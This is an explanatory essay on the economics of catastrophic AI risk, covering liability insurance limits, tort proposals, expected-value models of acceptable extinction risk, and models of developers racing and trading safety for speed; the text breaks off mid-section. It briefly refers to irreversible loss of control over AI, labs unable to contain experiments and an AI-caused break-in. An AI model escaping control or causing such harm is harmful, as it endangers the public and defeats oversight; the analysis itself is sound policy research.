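Insurance can pay for harm that exceeds a company's own assets, but developers may be unable to buy enough of it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Its existing policies may not be enough, whether the harm comes from misuse or from a model's own behaviour.

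Companies going public commonly list many risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, remarked in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning carries more weight because insurers are also wary. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, although few had taken effect so far. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a figure that Semafor noted sources disputed. If the figure was right, the insurance would have paid for 3% of a $10 billion accident. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to cover lawsuits.

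AI risk is hard to insure partly because insurers don't know which models their clients run or whether the claimed safety controls exist, as the think tank CSIS explains in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. They therefore can't work out how much extra to charge for clients who become careless once they have cover, or for the riskiest clients, who have the most reason to buy it.

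Developers don't have much reason to buy full cover either. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who insures himself for $100,000 spends 70% of his premium on losses he would never have to pay. For the developer in the basic example, the share is 99%. Full cover for a $100 trillion disaster would cost it $14.4 billion at a fair premium, and only $144 million of that would protect its own assets.

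Shavell shows that insurance leads to the right amount of care when the insurer can check a client's precautions and adjust the premium. When the insurer can't check, a fully insured developer may take less care than an uninsured one, since its own assets are no longer at risk. The same problem affects laws that require insurance, which Shavell (2005) studies as a remedy for the judgment-proof problem in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

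An uninsured developer lacks an outsider with a reason to care about its victims' losses. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to promote fire-resistant homes. Similarly, an insurer that covered a developer along with many hospitals and banks would gain if the developer's models became harder to misuse.

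The insurance gap probably matters most for accidents that cost billions or tens of billions of dollars. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law think insurance would be largely irrelevant after harm to a whole civilisation, but they expect most AI accidents to be much smaller.

### Charging for disasters in advance

Under current US law, a person injured by an AI system would usually have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says he thinks this will be extremely difficult, partly because courts don't treat a decision not to build the system as such a precaution. He would rather use strict liability, which courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

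Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident arises from the same kind of danger, courts add punitive damages for the larger disaster that could have happened, so that the company pays before such a disaster occurs.

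As a simplified example, suppose that a weakness in controlling AI agents is 1,000 times as likely to cause a $100 million accident as a $100 trillion disaster, and that the developer could pay only $1 trillion after the disaster, leaving $99 trillion unpaid. Adding a thousandth of the unpaid amount, or $99 billion, to the damages for each small accident would make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm.

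Anthropic has just enough cash to pay $99 billion. But if small accidents were only ten times as likely as the disaster, the punitive damages would be $9.9 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. If disaster came without any earlier accident, the developer would never pay. Weil concedes that his scheme would work badly if warning accidents are rare, or if the people running AI companies expect them to be rare.

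Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore base the punitive damages on how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a disaster. Someone would have to estimate that reduction and the odds of a disaster that has never happened. US courts have no precedent for punishing a company over harm that did not occur, and they generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

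Other scholars would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators set proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem: developers put other people at risk. He still argued for it as the central pillar in a talk listed as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Both sides accept that current tort law can't handle the whole risk.

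### Developers would die too

Some critics think the comparison with pollution is misleading. They argue that every technology has side effects, and that an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too. A rational developer who knew all the facts would therefore not want to risk extinction. On this view, the main problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do.

The critics are right that externalities are ordinary. A car maker imposes risks on pedestrians, but the harm from any one crash is tiny compared with the company's assets, so courts can make it pay. AI might cause harm many times larger than its developer's assets. This makes AI unusual but not unique, since nuclear power carries the same kind of risk.

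The risk of extinction gives a selfish AI developer a reason to protect his own life, but not everyone else's. For example, a founder who owns 1% of an AI company might value his life at $10 billion, a thousand times the figure that US agencies use. A six-week delay that costs the company $1.3 billion in gross profit would cost him $13 million, so he would want the delay only if it cut his chance of dying by more than about 1 in 770.

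If each of 8 billion lives is valued at the ordinary $10 million, the same $1.3 billion is worth paying for a delay that cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 60 million. The founder would refuse a delay that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, even though its benefit to humanity would far exceed that cost. Users also lose something by waiting six weeks, but their losses would have to reach about $100 trillion to justify the founder's threshold.

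The objection is much stronger when the risk is high. If the founder believed there was a 1% chance of extinction and that the delay would halve it, he would want the delay for his own sake. A company that pressed ahead anyway would need another reason, such as doubt about the danger or fear that a rival would go ahead. Most founders also care about their families and other people, which makes them more cautious than the founder in the example.

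In smaller disasters, however, developers may not share the danger. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people, nearly everyone at the responsible company would probably survive. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value in November.

Financial markets don't correct this problem either. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider the risk of extinction.

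### Are existing laws enough?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, believes that developers already have strong legal reasons to be careful. In September 2026 he pointed to existing liability for damage and cybersecurity failures and said "Apply that first", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He also told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that companies are free not to launch a product they think is unsafe. He said that if a lab can't contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and mentioned both criminal and civil liability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

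Huang accepts some oversight. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he supported auditors, and *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* (Whiteside) reports that he would accept new rules once there was a clear gap in existing law. He has an interest in avoiding a slowdown because Nvidia profits when developers buy more chips, but that doesn't make him wrong.

His argument is fairly strong for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim knows who caused the damage and OpenAI can afford to pay for it. Existing law can also make developers pay large sums. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors over pirated books.

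The argument fails when the harm far exceeds the company's value. After a $10 trillion disaster, Anthropic's market value would cover less than a fifth of the damage, even if its shares kept their price. Shareholders would lose no more than in a $1.75 trillion disaster, so civil liability gives them no further reason to prevent the larger one. Some people who have worked on safety at AI companies think harm on this scale is a real possibility. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any nuclear meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

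Huang's argument is stronger for criminal liability, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on how much a company owns. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties for people who would take too little care if only their assets were at stake, though he notes that punishment is costly for society. But prison also has a limit, because an executive can serve at most one lifetime, whether the disaster killed a thousand people or a million. Prosecutors would usually have to prove that particular people meant to cause harm or ignored a known danger, which could be difficult when hundreds of employees worked on the model.

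Closing a lab before it causes a disaster could avoid these problems, but someone would need the power to inspect the lab and decide that its controls weren't good enough. That is much closer to regulation than to suing a company afterwards.

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the case depends on negligence, Weil's account of the law suggests it will be hard to win, because the groups object to the decision to build the models at all. If they did win, Huang's confidence in existing law would look considerably more reasonable.

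## Accepting a high risk for a larger expected gain

The groups suing Anthropic and other developers allege that the companies knew how dangerous their models could be. Even if they know about a danger, people may go ahead. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still build it because the benefits would be enormous if all went well, or because somebody else would build it anyway. Even a person who cared about everyone equally could reason this way.

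The argument from benefits is a comparison of expected values. Let V0 be the value of the future without the new AI, let V1 be its value if the AI succeeds, and count a catastrophe as zero. Building is the better gamble when (1 − x) · V1 is greater than V0, where x is the chance of catastrophe. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

x* = 1 − V0/V1

If success would make the future twice as good, x* is 50%. If it would make the future 5% better, x* is a little under 5%.

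### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figure. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and society should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

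How long that takes depends on how much people gain from extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The ratio then reaches ten only after consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

Many economists prefer a utility function that flattens faster. They describe its curvature with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, consumption can't raise well-being above a fixed ceiling. Society should then stop running AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, a year of AI costs 12% of consumption from the start, and society shouldn't run it at all, even with logarithmic utility.

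In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest risk society should accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, so people live to 200.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
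|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff for acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate through better medicine raises it by 24. This is because extra consumption soon adds little to a good life, but a lower death rate directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

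Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy more that people value. If AI also lengthens lives, giving more weight to the future can raise the cutoff above 90%, because people in the future would live longer too.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, which could be better than taking even an acceptable gamble. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a pause to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases in which pausing was best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his cutoffs allow.

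In this model, rich people should be more cautious than poor people because extra consumption benefits them less. The hope of becoming even richer is therefore a weak reason for a billionaire founder to risk his life, and the hope of curing diseases is a better one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and joined the AI field because he thought it would speed up that work.

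### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society that accepts a risk still has reason to reduce it. With γ at 2, a society facing a 1% risk of extinction should develop AI for the sake of growth alone, since the risk is well below the 4.9% cutoff. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend on safety. With the same γ and the same 1% risk, his answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, as described earlier. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people cut back their activity to avoid Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

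The result changes a great deal when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| The starting risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
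| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones gives an approximation that helps explain these figures:

share of GDP ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

W is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of that risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. With a starting risk of 0.5%, W is about 0.30 and 1/(ξT) is 0.20, so the formula gives 10%, close to the exact 8.3%. The formula is much less accurate when the best spending is high, but it shows that the best spending falls to zero when W is smaller than 1/(ξT).

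In 65% of Jones's simulations, the best level of safety spending was at least 1% of GDP. When he allowed the starting risk to be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average best level rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. A developer who believes the risk is high should therefore usually want more safety spending than a sceptic, unless the developer also thinks money can't buy much safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

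### Bostrom's case for launching soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends accepting much higher risks than most of Jones's cutoffs allow. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

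This cutoff is only the risk above which superintelligence would no longer raise life expectancy. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 expected without it, but most people would surely refuse the gamble. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The cutoff is also high because the assumed gain in lifespan is huge. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

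Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Suppose the risk is 50% today, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and every year of life counts equally. With the lifespans he assumes, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year wait. Waiting is worthwhile at first because it lowers the risk by about five percentage points. After a little over nine years, the risk is down to about 19% and another year would remove less than two points, so it's time to launch. But someone with only five years left to live would want the launch today, despite the 50% risk. Bostrom therefore expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier date than young and healthy people.

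In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In many of the cases he tries, it's best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss and delay matters relatively less. He introduced the forum version by saying that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. The caveat did not reassure the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

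### One gamble, three answers

Consider a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone. A selfish person who believes Bostrom's lifespans should want it to go ahead.

A company's shareholders might also want to accept a high risk. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and success would make it worth $5 trillion. Counting only money, they should accept up to an 80% risk of losing everything. They would get much of the gain, but most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar gap between companies, where each gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Competition can make this worse, because companies may race for a prize even when its expected value is negative.

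The risk society should accept depends partly on whether AI lowers the death rate. With γ at 2, Jones's cutoff is 4.9% if AI brings only growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate, so society should refuse a 10% risk in the first case and accept it in the second. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people, who count only their own lives and not future generations, should be willing to take more.

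These calculations don't establish who has the right to accept the risk. A founder who accepts a 10% risk for himself also imposes it on about 8 billion other people, many of whom would refuse it.

### What insiders believe about the odds

Some people in the industry think the risk is about this high. Wang and Soni reported for Reuters that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, and that a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, had expressed a similar view. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was above 10%.

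These survey figures are researchers' beliefs, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. The researchers could be overestimating or underestimating the risk. Worried people may also be more likely to take jobs in safety, which would make safety researchers' estimates higher than those of other staff.

Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed number, as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. His view is compatible with Hubinger's estimate if Hubinger expects people to make some wrong choices.

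Hubinger still works at Anthropic, while Coxon has left. People who give similar odds can evidently disagree about whether to take part.

### If we stop, someone less careful will build it

A developer may think that building an AI poses a higher risk than humanity should accept, and still build it. If a rival will build the AI anyway, staying out won't prevent the risk from being taken. The developer then only has to ask whether its own participation raises or lowers the total risk.

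Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives several reasons. One is a version of this replacement argument: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also points to AI's great benefits and says he believes it can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Part of the reason for founding Anthropic was that a careful developer could make the total risk lower than it would be without the company.

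Suppose that a lone rival would build AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A second, more careful developer enters with a risk of 8% and an even chance of arriving first. If only the first AI matters, the total risk falls to

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 10% = 9%

But competition may also make both developers hurry. If this adds two points to each developer's risk, the total becomes

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12% = 11%

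The careful developer is still safer than its rival, yet its entry has made the world less safe. In general, let R be the rival's original risk, r the newcomer's, q the newcomer's chance of arriving first, and a the number of points that hurrying adds to both. Entry lowers the total risk only if

q · (R − r) > a

In the example, the left side is one point, so entry helps only if hurrying adds less than that.

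Amodei would reply that a careful company also makes its rivals more careful. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy published safety methods and take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates turn them down for lacking it. In the example, Anthropic's influence would have to cut the rival's risk by more than two points to make up for the hurry. Amodei believes such effects are strong, but his evidence is mostly his experience of recruiting. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

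The argument therefore needs several beliefs to hold together:

- A rival would build comparable AI at about the same time if the developer stopped.
- The developer is safer than that rival and has a good chance of arriving first.
- Its participation doesn't speed up the others much, or else it makes them safer by enough to compensate.
- The danger comes mainly from the first AI. If both developers release their systems and the risks are independent, the total in the example is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or 17.2%, even without any hurry.

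The belief about timing has some support. Amodei thinks that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If he is right, a company that quit might delay powerful AI by only a few months. A careful company that stayed ahead could use those months to test its finished system, and Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at that stage. But the lead helps only if the company is willing to give it up to do that testing.

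Rivals also may not fully replace a company that slows down. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for the industry as a whole, its rivals slow part of the way too. This reduces risk, though much less than a rule that binds everyone would.

Every developer can believe the replacement argument at the same time. For example, two companies might each put their own risk at 8% and the other's at 10%. Each would conclude that joining in lowers the total risk from 10% to 9%. But if the true figure for both is 10% and competition adds two percentage points, the total is 12%, and the companies have together increased the risk they both meant to reduce.

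Two rival AI companies can't both be the safer one, but each can be right that the other would carry on without it, because each sees the other working and takes this as proof that stopping would be useless. If both stopped and nobody else replaced them, the AI wouldn't be built. The argument for continuing is also very convenient for people who want to keep an interesting and well-paid job, so they may accept it on weaker evidence than they would normally require.

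Someone who sincerely believes the argument should welcome a rule that binds every developer, because rivals could not then take the place of a developer that slowed down. Amodei does propose coordinating with China and a law to pace the most advanced AI. A developer that opposed all shared limits would need a different defence, such as the claim that foreign rivals would ignore them.

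## How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

In the replacement example, competition made both developers hurry and added two percentage points to each one's risk. Researchers have built several models to explain why developers would hurry and how much safety they would give up.

### A race won by the highest score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level s.

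*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assigns a payoff of 1 to a team that wins without a disaster and 0 to everyone if there is a disaster. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0.4, a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster, relative to winning safely oneself.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, and staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. It will overtake if

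s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

If its lead is smaller than the enmity, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. Otherwise, it can take every precaution. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the risk would be 50%.

Extra teams raise the risk because they shorten the leader's lead. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. When μ is large, teams usually differ by more than they would lose by being fully safe.

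Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. It also loses x in safety in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

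This is always safer than full information, under which average safety is at most μ/(e(n + 1)).

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 45% |

*Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising its finding that information about rivals' progress can increase the danger. This happens because a team that sees a rival close behind must drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts.

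### Sharing the prize

Teams could put more effort into safety if losing the race mattered less to them. Bova and colleagues study a "Windfall Clause", under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and μ and enmity are both 1. Both promise to give away half the prize, and each values a dollar given to the chosen causes at 60 cents. In Bova and colleagues' formulas, the promise affects behaviour as much as cutting enmity to 0.625 would. The risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28 because the prize, though smaller, is much more likely to survive. If the firms promised to give away the whole prize, neither would care who won, so the risk would be zero and each firm's expected payoff would be 0.60.

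The result depends on the 60 cents. If shareholders put no value on the donations, the promise makes the prize smaller without making losing any less painful by comparison, and safety doesn't improve. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might also become powerful enough to break its promise. To get firms to join, they suggest that the clause should bind nobody until every competitor has signed.

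### When unsafe play spreads

Developers may also learn by copying whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers racing over many rounds. In each round, SAFE play costs c, while UNSAFE play costs nothing and is v times as fast. The developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. With probability f, an UNSAFE developer gets caught and receives nothing for that round. The table gives a developer's payoff for one round.

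| Its own play | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − f) · b/(v + 1) + f · b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − f) · vb/(v + 1) | (1 − f²) · b/2 |

Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5. If nobody ever catches unsafe play, it earns more than safe play against both a safe rival (2.4 versus 1) and an unsafe one (2 versus 0.6). If inspectors catch it half the time, it still earns more against a safe rival (1.2 versus 1) but less against an unsafe one (1.5 versus 1.8).

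The developer that finishes first also wins a prize, B, which the two share if they tie. But a developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability d of a setback in which it loses everything. When the prize is large and near, the payoffs from individual rounds hardly matter. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, so two safe developers each get B/2W per round from the prize. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast and each get (1 − d) · vB/2W per round on average. The two are therefore better off if both play safe than if both play unsafe when d is above 1 − 1/v.

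But an unsafe developer that faces a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe play earns more only when

B/2W > (1 − d) · (vB/W + vB/2W), or d > 1 − 1/(3v)

With v at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between them, unsafe play spreads even though all the developers would do better if everyone played safe. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94% because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the rest.

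Neither threshold depends on f, the chance of getting caught. An inspector who can take away only one round's revenue has little influence on a developer that is close to an enormous prize. When the prize is far away, monitoring matters much more, and developers may even be more cautious than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to bystanders, so a risk that suits the developers could still be far too high for everyone else.

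### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching human-level AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. Human-level AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

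Each firm also expects to gain from the industry reaching human-level AI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, each expects to lose but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner gets $1 trillion if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm $500 billion, including any that stayed out. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% with two firms racing, 30% with three, 38% with four and 44% with five. Each racing firm then expects to gain $300 billion with two in the race and $83 billion with three, but to lose $35 billion with four and $108 billion with five. The fifth firm still joins, because staying out while the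 other four race would cost it an expected $190 billion.

All five would be better off if nobody built the AI. This may explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that these leaders may have motives besides public spirit, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each firm.

In the model, mergers can sometimes improve welfare by reducing the number of competing firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power could increase the risk. A cautious public project could also help, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

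A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may also persuade its rivals to slow down. They would have little reason to follow if it could quietly speed up again a month later.

### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan tries to separate competition from other reasons to hurry. In his model, three labs pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three.

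Another month of delay is worthwhile for a lab only if it removes enough danger. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The reduction in H that a lab demands from one month's delay is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so it will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes three times as much hazard as would be needed if the lab counted all of it. κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a head start helps. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's final value, at a half.

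The total is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, harm to the other labs for 0.50, and the contest for 7.5. If the labs chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept a month's delay for only 0.25%.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
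| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, each counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the labs already counted all the hazard they added, the risk would start at 33%, and removing the contest would account for only 39% of the same total reduction. The contest's share is 65% when averaged over both orders, removing it first or second. Labs race at full speed only when they both compete and ignore part of the danger, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept much more of it for the same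 prize.

The contest's share is large partly because of the model's assumptions. Gan had no measurement of how much a head start helps, so he chose the value of κ that makes labs spend 50% of their compute on research. This attributes to the contest whatever impatience and harm to the other labs do not explain. The 75% risk is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, the labs would race that fast without any contest.

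The model also suggests that labs partly cancel out safety improvements by racing harder. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

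When only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A small slowdown hardly changes the rivals' behaviour, and if the prize were smaller compared with what labs own anyway, the rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

Labs could also end the contest by publishing every capability finding immediately, because then nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

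### Holding back without a common rule

Rivals may sometimes restrain one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what this knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

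Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it advances at full speed, β the rate at which a rival's full-speed progress reduces that profit, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any point above the safe level, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

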